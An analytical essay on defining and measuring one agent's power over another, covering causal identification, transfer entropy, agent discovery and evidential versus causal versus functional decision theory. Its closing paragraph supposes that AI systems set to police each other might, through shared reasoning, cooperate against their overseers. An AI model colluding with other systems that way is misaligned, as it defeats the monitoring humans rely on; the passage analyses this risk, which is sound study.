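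The economist Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the problem to watching a person and their reflection move together. The reflection might cause the person's movements, the person might cause the reflection's, or something else might cause both. Someone who knew nothing about optics or people could not tell which of these was true, however long they watched.

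The records still limit the possible values of M(do). In 100 typical votes, A votes yes in 50, and B votes yes in 45 of those and 5 of the others. We don't know how B would have voted in the other 50 if A had voted yes. So if A had voted yes every time, B would have voted yes between 45 and 95 times. By the same reasoning, if A had voted no every time, B would have voted yes between 5 and 55 times. M(do) for A's vote on B's must therefore be between 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

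Manski recommends starting with a range like this and then seeing how far each assumption narrows it. Stronger assumptions make the answer more precise but less credible. For example, if A's support never makes B less likely to vote yes, M(do) can't be below 0. Without any assumptions, the range always includes 0, so records alone can never prove that A has any effect on B.

### When two agents influence each other

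A and B may also influence each other. Suppose they are bakers who set the price of a loaf each week, and let a and b be how far each price is from its usual level:

a = βb + u

b = γa + v

If B raises his price by a penny, A raises hers by β pence, and if A raises hers by a penny, B raises his by γ pence. The term u covers everything else that affects A's price, and v covers everything else that affects B's. We assume u and v are independent.

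Variance measures how much a quantity varies, and covariance, written cov, measures how far two quantities vary together. Price records give us three such numbers, which are the variance of a, the variance of b and cov(a, b). But there are four unknowns, namely β, γ and the variances of u and v. Very different answers can therefore fit the same records:

| β (A's response to B) | γ (B's response to A) | Variance of u | Variance of v |
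|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |

In every row, both prices have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. In the first row only A has any control over the other's price, and in the last row only B does.

We can solve this if we find something that moves only A. Suppose A's flour supplier, which doesn't sell to B, sometimes changes its price, z, for reasons that have nothing to do with B. The supplier's price then affects B's price only by way of A's. Since z is unrelated to v, the second equation gives:

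cov(z, b) = γ × cov(z, a)

γ = cov(z, b) / cov(z, a)

For example, if a 10-pence rise in the supplier's price goes with a 4-pence rise in A's price and a 2-pence rise in B's, then γ = 2/4 = 0.5. Economists call z an instrument. It changes A's price from outside, roughly as an experimenter would.

Knowing γ also lets us find β. We can calculate v as b − γa and use it as an instrument, because it moves B's price and is independent of u. If a festival raises demand at both bakeries, u and v are related, so v no longer works as an instrument. The formula for γ still works, but to find β we need a separate factor that directly changes only B's price, such as a wage rise at B's bakery.

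The hard part is knowing that z moves only A. If A's supplier raised its price because wheat was scarce, B's supplier probably raised its price too. We can't observe v until we know γ, so we can't check this by comparing z with v and have to know something about the flour trade instead.

### Influence within a group

A group may also influence its members. Students in a hard-working class may work hard because the others do. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, studied whether data on behaviour can reveal such an effect. In a simple version of his model:

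hours of study = k + β × class average + c × own ability

Averaging this over the class and rearranging gives:

class average = (k + c × average ability) / (1 − β)

The students' abilities determine the class average, so the average can't vary independently of them. Manski calls the resulting difficulty the reflection problem. It makes β impossible to identify in two opposite cases:

- If every class has the same average ability, every class also has the same average hours. The effect of the class average is then the same for everyone, and we can't separate it from k.
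- If all the students in each class have the same ability, then with k = 0 each student works c × ability / (1 − β) hours. Taking β = 0 and c = 1 gives hours equal to ability, and so does taking β = 0.5 and c = 0.5.

Ability therefore has to vary both within classes and between them. Suppose that within a class, each extra point of ability goes with one more hour of study, so c = 1. Between classes, suppose each extra point of average ability goes with two more hours of average study time. Then 1/(1 − β) = 2, so β = 0.5.

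This assumes that classmates' ability has no effect of its own. Perhaps able classmates ask interesting questions, which makes everyone want to study more, however little those classmates study. The same figures would then fit β = 0 with a direct effect of one hour per point of average ability. The difference matters for control because, if a teacher persuades one student to work harder, the others will follow only if β is above 0.

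Manski also shows that behaviour alone can't reveal which group people are responding to. Suppose a researcher knows each student's achievement, ability and ethnicity. If the researcher assumes that students follow others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit the hypothesis that everyone matches their group. If the researcher instead assumes that students follow everyone of the same ethnicity, the same data will fit the hypothesis that the group has no effect. Manski thinks this helps explain why economists and sociologists have kept such different views of social influence.

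### Friends who resemble each other

Even though each person has different friends, influence is hard to separate from homophily, the tendency to make friends with people like oneself, in records of friendships. Shalizi and Thomas imagine parents asking their son Ian whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might say yes because Joey would inspire him, or because they became friends through a shared love of thrills. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian off the bridge only in the first case.

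Suppose half of all people are thrill-seekers and friends are always of the same type. In any month, a thrill-seeker jumps into the river with probability 0.8 and anyone else with probability 0.2, and nobody influences anybody. If Joey jumps in June, there is a 0.8 chance that he is a thrill-seeker, and so the same chance that Ian is. Ian then jumps in July with this probability:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

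If Joey doesn't jump in June, the probability that Ian jumps in July is only 0.32. Taking Ian's own past into account reduces the gap without removing it. If Ian didn't jump in June, he jumps in July with probability 0.50 if Joey jumped in June and 0.24 if Joey didn't.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unobserved trait affects both who becomes friends and how they behave, we can't identify one friend's effect on another without strong further assumptions. Assuming that the variables are linearly related is not enough. They discuss a study of a messaging service that tried to separate influence from similarity by comparing users who matched on 46 characteristics. The effect of any other trait that shaped both friendships and users' choices would still look like influence.

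Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler proposed a test using one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. A common cause, such as a new restaurant near both of them, should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning by simulating networks of 400 people who never influenced each other. People preferred to name friends with a typical value of a hidden trait, so the people named differed systematically from the people naming them. The estimated effects in the two directions differed, with the same one larger in about 77 per cent of 5,000 simulations, although both true effects were zero.

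Influence can also be mistaken for a difference in taste. In another simulation, people repeatedly copied their friends, most of whom shared a visible trait with them. Choices that started out random became associated with the trait, although it had no effect on anyone's choices. A researcher who surveyed these people but ignored their friendships might conclude that tastes differed by trait, when in fact people were copying each other.

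The most direct remedy Shalizi and Thomas suggest is to measure the traits that affect either friendship or behaviour. Another is to ignore the friendships, repeatedly divide everyone into two random halves and see whether one half's past helps to predict the other half's behaviour. On average, it will help only if people influence each other. They admit that this test may be too weak to detect much, and it fails if one person's hidden trait directly affects another's behaviour.

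### Does it help to know who moved first?

Statisticians have turned the idea that causes come before effects into formal tests. A *Granger-causes* B, in a sense named after the economist Clive Granger, if A's past improves forecasts of B beyond what B's own past provides. Transfer entropy, which the physicist Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer*, expresses a similar improvement in bits. Its simplest version is:

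transfer entropy from A to B = H(B's next act | B's last act) − H(B's next act | B's last act, A's last act)

H is the average number of bits we lack about B's next act when we know what comes after the bar. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) notes that the two tests are equivalent for Gaussian variables, which follow a bell curve.

Suppose A tosses a coin every day, and the next day B copies A's act 90 per cent of the time. B's own past doesn't help to predict B's next act, so our uncertainty about that act is 1 bit. Knowing A's last act reduces this to 0.47 bits. The transfer entropy is therefore 0.53 bits from A to B and 0 from B to A, which correctly shows that A leads.

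But a good forecaster gets the same score as a leader. Suppose the chameleon, who correctly guesses 90 per cent of the Senate's decisions, announces his vote a day early. If each bill independently has a 50 per cent chance of passing, the transfer entropy from him to the Senate is 0.53 bits. The transfer entropy from the Senate to him is 0, since past decisions don't help to predict his next announcement. By this test, he is the leader, although his announcements change nothing.

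A hidden common cause can also mislead the test. If the adviser speaks to A on Monday and to B on Tuesday, A's vote will help predict B's even though neither influences the other. Schreiber points out that we can remove the effect of a known common cause by including it among the things we already know. When we do this with the adviser's advice, the transfer entropy falls to 0. In one of Schreiber's examples, a sleeping patient's heart rate seemed to drive his breathing more than the reverse, but Schreiber concedes that both might be responding to something else.

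The test can also miss complete control. Suppose A votes yes and no on alternate days, and B always copies A's last vote. B's votes also alternate, so B's own past predicts them perfectly, and the transfer entropy from A to B is 0. Yet changing A's vote would always change B's next vote. *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes* (2017) treats transfer entropy as a measure of predictability, not causality, which is the right reading in all these cases.

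### Why games are harder

People in a game respond to what they expect others to do, even if those actions never happen. A shop owner might close every Sunday for ten years because an inspector would fine the shop for opening. The record would show no fines, just as it would if there were no inspector and the owner wanted a day off, so it can't show whether the inspector controls the owner. The same problem arises with a president's unused veto, because a threat is carried out less often when it works well.

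We can learn the inspector's policy from mistakes. If a new assistant opens the shop by accident on one Sunday in a hundred, ten years will provide about five chances to see whether a fine follows. But this would not show that the owner stays shut because of the policy. To find that out, we would want to see whether the shop opened after the council abolished the fine.

Several equilibria may also fit the same record. Suppose Dahl's man on the corner calls "right" every morning, and everyone keeps right. The drivers might be ignoring him, or they might all be ready to switch if he called "left". We can't tell which until he calls "left". Even then, combining data from several towns could be misleading. If drivers follow such a man in half of the towns and ignore him in the others, the average M(do) is 0.5, which is wrong for every town.

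An experiment may also change the policies it is supposed to reveal, so its result depends on whether the players know about it. Suppose drivers obey the policeman because his signals usually mean that the road ahead is blocked. If an experimenter secretly has him signal at random for a short time, the drivers will keep obeying him, and M(do) will be high. If they find out, they will stop obeying him, and M(do) will be close to 0.

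Some games also violate an assumption of the causal model itself. In Judea Pearl's standard version, the equations must have exactly one solution for each set of background conditions. If two drivers each want to keep to the same side of the road as the other, the equations have two solutions, both left and both right, so his model doesn't apply.

White and Chalak (2009), in *Settable Systems*, drop the requirement that the equations determine a unique outcome. Each variable has a setting, which others respond to, and a response, which the agent would choose given the others' settings. If we set driver A to left, driver B's response is left, and if we set A to right, B's response is right. A's effect on B is therefore well defined, even though the equations don't determine which side the two would choose if left alone.

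The researcher also has to specify which agents' choices to determine together. In the earlier example, two firms face a price of 12 minus their total output. If their choices are determined separately and Firm 1's output is set to 6 units, Firm 2 responds by making 3. If their choices are determined together, each firm makes 4. When there are several equilibria, a settable system needs an explicit rule for choosing between them, whereas the causal games of Hammond and colleagues leave the choice open and cover all the equilibria at once.

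Settable systems make an effect well defined, but records may not be enough to identify it. Chalak, Lu and White, in *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems*, use the framework to connect Granger causality with direct causes and develop practical tests. The chameleon and adviser examples show why any such test needs assumptions about what the researcher hasn't observed.

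### Discovering agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, describes how enough experiments can reveal which parts of a system are agents, what they want and what they respond to. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would behave the same way if someone converted the heater into a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with its designers counts as an agent.

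In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

An experimenter could move the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy. This shows how the cheese's position affects the result but gives the mouse no chance to adapt. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left in most rounds and lets the mouse learn this, the mouse will start choosing left. The full procedure uses both kinds of intervention:

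1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them and see whether the other changes. Repeat this for every pair. The variables include rules, such as the mouse's policy and how often it slips, as well as particular acts and outcomes.
2. If a policy responds to a change, find out why by cutting off later effects. The mouse adapts to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If position stopped mattering, it would no longer adapt. But it adapts to a change in where the cheese is even if getting the cheese has no further effects. Getting the cheese is therefore its payoff, and its position is only a means.
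3. Classify the acts whose policies adapt in this way as decisions, and group them with the payoffs they serve. Each group is one agent.

To test who controls whom in the shop example, an experimenter would change the rule about fines and see whether the shopkeeper's policy changed, then change the shopkeeper's policy and see whether the inspector's behavior changed. This could reveal a threat that went unseen during ten years of uneventful Sundays.

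Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph under five assumptions. In simplified form, they are:

- Every agent's acts can affect its own payoff, and different agents have separate payoffs.
- Agents know about any change in the rules and respond in the best way.
- Agents don't switch between equally good policies for no reason.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of a payoff.
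- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any fixed way.

The last assumption is realistic for a computer simulation but hardly for a senate. The first matters most for power, and Kenton and colleagues give examples where it fails. In one, a person and a robot share a payoff, and the procedure treats them as one agent. In another, A's act affects only B's payoff, while B's act affects both payoffs. A could still gain by adopting a policy that B responds to, but the procedure holds B's policy fixed while it tests A's. It therefore finds that A has nothing to gain and classifies A's act as chance.

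A gunman who loses nothing by firing is in the same position. His shot harms only the victim, and he gets the wallet only because the victim responds to his rule for when to fire. The procedure would therefore not classify him as an agent, even though he is one of the clearest examples of someone with power over another.

The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If nobody records whether the mouse gets the cheese, anyone using the procedure will conclude that the mouse cares about its position for its own sake.

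### Is a definition useful without data?

Dahl's essay ends with a dialogue between a theorist and an operationalist, who wants to replace power with a set of practical measures. The operationalist doubts that power can be a clear and measurable concept like mass in physics. The theorist answers that M is measurable in principle, because we can imagine making all the observations it needs with known techniques. Watching every senator before every vote would be extremely difficult, but it wouldn't defy the laws of nature.

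This is a good defence of M, but M(do) is harder to measure. Even a perfect record of how A and B voted would not show whether A led B, because we would also need to know how B would have voted if A had voted differently. More observation helps only if it covers more than votes, such as the adviser's telephone calls or a factor that influences only A. The operationalist therefore had more reason for pessimism than the dialogue suggests.

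The operationalist's proposal would make the problem worse. M would become "Power 1", and A and B would each have 0.8 of it over the other in all three arrangements, so nobody would have a reason to look for the adviser. The theorist expects that identifying faults in practical measures will help researchers invent better ones. Instruments are an example, since the flour supplier interests only someone who already knows that the correlation between the bakers' prices isn't the effect they want to measure.

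A definition therefore doesn't fail just because we lack data. It would have a much more serious problem if two people could agree about the result of every possible experiment and still disagree about whether A had power over B. M(do) avoids this problem for the committee, because the two experiments on A's and B's votes would show who leads. In a game, M(do) avoids it only if we also specify who knows about the experiment and which equilibrium the players are in.

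## Can an agent control what it does not cause?

An act can be evidence for something without causing it. The chameleon's yes vote was good evidence that a bill would pass, but it didn't help the bill pass. Some decision theorists think an agent can still control certain things through acts that are only evidence for them. We can call this correlational control.

In their main example, A plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against B, a near-copy of A in another room. Neither can affect the other's choice, but whichever act A chooses, there is a 90 per cent chance that B has chosen the same one. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

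Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the act that it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. A's expected payoffs are then:

Cooperate: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

Defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

So A should cooperate. Under *causal decision theory*, however, an agent should consider only what its act would cause. A's act has no effect on B, and A does better by defecting whatever B does, so A should defect.

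Evidential decision theory uses the same probabilities as Dahl's M, and causal decision theory uses the same ones as M(do). If x is B cooperating and w is A cooperating, M is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while M(do) is 0. Even under evidential decision theory, a weak correlation isn't enough, because with these payoffs A should cooperate only if the chance that their choices match is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

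The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that a dilemma between psychological twins is a version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. But the agent's choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one would have.

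### The exact copy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends correlational control with a thought experiment. Someone copies a deterministic computer program, puts the two copies far apart and gives them identical inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Because the copies are identical, they will make the same choice, so each gets a million if it sends the money and only a thousand if it doesn't. Carlsmith thinks it makes no sense for a program to reason as if it could take the thousand and receive the million too.

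Carlsmith means "control" seriously. If each program has a whiteboard, either can get any message onto the other's board by writing it on its own. A program offered ten million dollars to make the boards differ would fail, whatever it tried. Carlsmith accepts that nothing passes between the two rooms, and that a program can't change what the other one does in the way that someone changes the contents of a fridge. But in a deterministic world nobody can change the future in that way either, because the past has already fixed it. If we can still control the future in such a world, he sees no reason why control should be limited to what we cause.

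Carlsmith's appeal to what is possible rules out too much. If both programs are going to take the thousand, then given their code and inputs, it is impossible for only one of them to send the million, but it is just as impossible for both to send it. A program that could consider only possible outcomes would have nothing to decide. To deliberate, it has to imagine acts that it won't perform, and the dispute is about what to hold fixed while imagining them. Determinism alone doesn't settle whether to hold fixed the other program's act, as causal decision theorists do, or the fact that the two programs' acts match, as Carlsmith does.

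Determinism also causes trouble for causal decision theory. Suppose A must take one of two bets, both on whether the past determined that A would take the second bet.

| | It was | It wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the first bet** | wins 10 | loses 1 |
| **A takes the second bet** | wins 1 | loses 10 |

A can't affect the past, and the first bet is better in both columns. Yet if determinism is true, anyone who takes the first bet loses 1 and anyone who takes the second wins 1. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has written about bets like this. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Ahmed's examples support evidential decision theory but that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, and he proposes a new theory to handle both. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends causal decision theory against a related dilemma, partly by treating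 the laws of nature as predictors.

The near-copy is a less convincing example of control than the exact copy. Carlsmith imagines practising with play money, where A might decide by making up a sentence and counting its letters. An exact copy would still match A, but a near-copy would soon make up a different sentence and match A only about half the time. Carlsmith replies that only the correlation when real payoffs are at stake matters. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to do, but it means that A's supposed control over B lasts only while A chooses in its usual way.

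### Good news and good effects

Causal decision theorists reply that an act can be a sign of a good outcome without helping to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss should raise our expectation of heads on the second, but the first toss doesn't influence the second. Someone who wanted heads on the second toss would gain nothing by turning the coin to heads after the first. Similarly, A's cooperating is a sign that B is the cooperative type, but it doesn't make B more cooperative.

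Cooperators end up richer, averaging 2.7 instead of 1.4, which is the obvious objection to defecting. Causal decision theorists say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, who find a million dollars waiting for them and then leave $1,000 behind. Carlsmith points out that nobody is handing out such rewards in the case of the copies. But a causal theorist can still say that cooperators do well because their opponents usually cooperate, and that each of them would have done better by defecting. Causal theorists can also agree that A should train itself to cooperate before anyone makes the copy. This would be ordinary causal control, because the training would cause both A and its copy to cooperate later.

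Defenders of evidential decision theory don't treat every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but someone with the gene gains nothing by giving up. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes the usual response, the tickle defence. A person who notices a craving for a cigarette already has the evidence about the gene, so smoking adds no further evidence. The same reasoning applies to the chameleon. Once he expects a bill to pass, its chance of passing is 0.9 whether he votes yes or no. An outside observer calculates an M of 0.8 from his record, but the chameleon has no reason to use that figure.

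Other misleading correlations survive the tickle defence. *ACDT*, an essay proposing a modified causal decision theory, discusses a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these is true:

1. There are no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
2. There are termites, and she won't pay when she gets the letter.

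Once she has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so under evidential decision theory she should pay. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. Suppose one house in 100 has them. If all the owners would pay, the 99 without termites get letters. If all of them would refuse, only the one with termites gets a letter. One house in 100 has termites in both cases. Among owners who receive a letter, M for paying and having no termites is 1, but only because of how the predictor chooses who gets a letter.

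Vassend's own argument uses an example without copies or predictors. Someone with no technical skill owns a computer that works well but sometimes freezes, and there is no repair shop nearby. It seems obvious that leaving the computer alone won't influence how well it works, and that tampering with it will make it worse. Together, these claims imply that the owner should leave it alone. Vassend argues that they can't both be true in evidential decision theory, where "won't influence" has to mean "doesn't change the probability".

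To see why, suppose the owner has a 10 per cent chance of tampering. The computer will work with probability 0.95 if he leaves it alone and 0.50 if he tampers. Before he decides, the probability that it will work is:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905

Learning that he will leave the computer alone raises this probability to 0.95, so leaving it alone counts as an improvement. The overall probability is an average of the probability given that he tampers and the probability given that he doesn't. If the overall probability equals the one given that he doesn't tamper, it must also equal the one given that he does, and then tampering does no harm. In a causal model, by contrast, we can compare tampering with what the computer would do if nobody interfered.

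Evidential decision theory still gives the right advice here, since 0.95 is more than 0.50, but Vassend objects that it can't express the reason for the advice. That matters more for a definition of control than for a decision, because a measure of the owner's influence shouldn't depend on how likely he was to tamper. If that chance were 50 per cent, the probability before he decided would be 0.725, and by doing nothing he would seem to have improved the computer much more.

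### Choosing the output of a shared computation

According to Yudkowsky's *Causal decision theories*, a causal decision theorist works out the consequences of a choice by imagining that only the agent's physical act is different and running the laws of physics forward from there. Under *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky helped to develop, an agent instead chooses what its decision procedure will do everywhere it runs. If A and B decide by the same calculation, A should treat itself as choosing the result for both.

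*Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, Soares's reply to Carlsmith, compares control without causation to two calculators. One person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331 before making a bet. Later, someone else uses another calculator to find out whether 1,331 is prime, which includes the same check. The second calculation didn't cause the bet, but the same arithmetic fact determined both results.

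We can get the 90 per cent match between A and B by supposing that B does the same calculation as A 80 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. The table shows A's average payoffs.

| | Same calculation (80%) | Coin toss (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |

Soares recommends splitting problems up like this because everyone agrees that A should defect in the coin toss, which leaves only the first column in dispute. A causal decision theorist would object to the column itself, because A's defecting wouldn't make B defect.

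A and B could also match for a different reason. Suppose they decide in different ways but went to the same school, which leaves most of its pupils either trusting or suspicious. They might still match 90 per cent of the time. Changing the result of A's calculation would then not affect B, so functional decision theory would presumably recommend defecting. The choice between the theories therefore depends on why A and B match as well as how often.

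### Which variable does the agent set?

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show where the theories differ. Their mechanised graphs, like the causal games described earlier, include an agent's policy as one of the causes of its act. If U is the agent's payoff, d an act, o what the agent has observed and π a policy, the agent should choose the option with the highest value of:

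Evidential: E[U | d, o]

Causal: E[U | do(d), o]

Functional: E[U | do(π)]

E[U | …] is the expected payoff under the stated condition. An evidential theorist treats the act as evidence about the world, a causal theorist sets the act, and a functional theorist sets the policy. The functional formula leaves out the observation o because the agent chooses one policy that covers every observation it might make.

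In the physical graph for the copies, arrows run from the shared code to each agent's policy and from each policy to that agent's act. Suppose again that B follows the shared code 80 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. We can then work out how much each change from defecting to cooperating affects B:

| What we change | Increase in the probability that B cooperates |
|---|---|
| A's act | 0 |
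| A's policy | 0 |
| The shared code | 0.8 |

Functional decision theorists use a different graph, with an arrow from A's policy to B's. They reason that if the code produced a different policy for A, it would produce a different one for B too. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical-causal graph. In this graph, changing A's policy raises the probability that B cooperates by 0.8. Both sides can accept the figures in the table, but they disagree about whether A's choice sets only its own policy or the result of the code it shares with B.

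Newcomb's problem differs from the case of the copies because the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's policy, so an arrow runs from the policy to the prediction even in the physical graph. MacDermott and colleagues find that a causal theorist who chose policies instead of acts would therefore take one box but still defect against a copy. The agent's influence on the predictor is like the president's influence on a Congress that anticipates his veto. It requires only that the policy existed when the predictor examined it. This makes the case of the copies the better test of correlational control.

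The logical-causal graph has a serious practical weakness, because the control it describes is hard to test. If we tossed a coin to decide A's act, B would match it only half the time, so we would find no control. A functional theorist can fairly object that the coin interrupted the calculation that linked A and B, but then no experiment on A alone could show A's control over B. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn the effects of a logical intervention.

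*ACDT* suggests that an agent learn from experience which arrows to draw from its own act. The agent starts with a causal graph, adds possible arrows from its act to everything else, and keeps the graph that makes the best predictions. After playing against an identical copy for a while, it would keep an arrow from its act to the copy's and start to cooperate. But that arrow makes good predictions only while the copy varies its acts in exactly the same way as the agent. If the agent alone began to toss a coin to choose its acts, the arrow would no longer predict what the copy does, whereas an arrow from a policeman's signal to obedient drivers would still predict what the drivers do if the policeman tossed a coin.

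### Control over an earlier event

In *Mechanical Choices* (2020), Michael Moore defends a kind of control that runs backwards in time. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported brain activity that began before people consciously intended to move. For the sake of argument, Moore accepts a controversial reading of this result, in which the brain activity causes both the intention and the movement, and the intention causes nothing.

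He then imagines something like the following. A man with a paralysed finger is connected to a machine that detects this brain activity and sets off a bomb. He knows how the machine works and wants the bomb to explode, so he forms the intention to move his finger. The arrows are:

brain activity → intention

brain activity → machine → explosion

The intention doesn't cause the explosion, but Moore thinks the man controls the explosion and is responsible for it. According to Moore, the man controls the earlier brain activity by forming the intention, because the intention could not have occurred without that activity. Moore calls this backtracking control. He limits it to cases where something like a law of nature guarantees the earlier event, since otherwise people would control far too much of the past.

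A simpler explanation of why the man seems responsible is that, before he intended to move his finger, he had planned to use the machine by forming that intention. The earlier plan caused the brain activity, which caused the explosion, so his control ran forwards in time. If Moore replies that the plan also caused nothing, then none of the man's decisions had any effect, and it is much less clear that he was responsible.

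Even a guaranteed connection isn't enough for control. If a surgeon used an electrode to produce the man's intention directly, this would not cause the brain activity that usually comes before it.

### Would it be power over another agent?

Even if correlational control exists, it is hard to see it as one agent's power over another. In the example of the near-copies, A's act is evidence of B's, and B's is equally good evidence of A's. M is 0.8 in both directions. More generally, if we record each agent's act as 1 or 0:

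M for A over B = cov(A, B) / variance of A

M for B over A = cov(A, B) / variance of B

Correlation between two agents' actions holds in both directions, with the same sign. If correlation were enough for power, power would always be mutual, and drivers would have power over the policeman directing them.

Evidential decision theorists can avoid this result. A driver has already seen the signal when he decides whether to turn, so his turning gives him no new evidence about it. But the asymmetry then comes from what the driver knows. Suppose a hypnotist tells someone how to vote and makes him forget the instruction. He follows it 90 per cent of the time, without feeling any pull towards it. When he decides, his vote is evidence of what the hypnotist said. He would therefore have correlational control over the instruction, although nearly all the power in this case belongs to the hypnotist.

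Carlsmith accepts the symmetry, saying first that each copy is the other's puppet and then that it is truer to say neither is. Soares thinks that neither controls the other, because the algorithm they share governs both. His example is two people in a stag hunt, where each does best to hunt the stag if the other does too. Both do the same simple reasoning and hunt the stag. If they instead had to draw a funny picture, with a bonus for drawing the same one, they would probably fail to match, because each drawing would depend on much more about the person than that reasoning. Soares does think an agent controls a predictor that looks at the agent and copies its answer, but in that case the predictor does not influence the agent.

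Symmetry alone doesn't show that the copies lack power, because power can be mutual. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has power over the other's payoff, and two bakers can each affect the other's prices. But the bakers' effects on each other are separate. If baker B started to ignore baker A's prices, A would lose power over B, but B could keep power over A. One copy's correlational control over the other can't be removed while the reverse remains, because a single correlation accounts for both.

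Correlational control also gives A very little ability to command B. A can "get" B to cooperate only by cooperating itself. An agent with power over B would want to defect while B cooperated, for a payoff of 5, but the correlation makes that outcome unlikely. Carlsmith considers a copy with different goals, such as one that wants paperclips while the original wants a flourishing society. If their choices still match, each can expect the other's help. This is closer to power, but it resembles a bargain made without negotiation.

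A better conclusion is that deliberation and power need different concepts. Someone deciding what to do may want to use all the evidence each option would provide, including evidence about people who think like them. A definition of power has to specify what each agent's actions would change. Someone can therefore cooperate with a copy of themselves, and be right to, without having any power over it. Carlsmith seems close to this view when he tells Soares that their disagreement about who controls whom may be about the best way to talk.

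Distinguishing these concepts also helps predict what agents will do. MacDermott and colleagues mention proposals for making AI systems police each other, which rely on each system defecting against the others. Systems that reasoned like functional decision theorists might instead cooperate against their overseers. An M(do) of 0 between the systems' acts would not rule this out, since they could cooperate without influencing one another. Anyone who could edit their shared code would have power over all of them.
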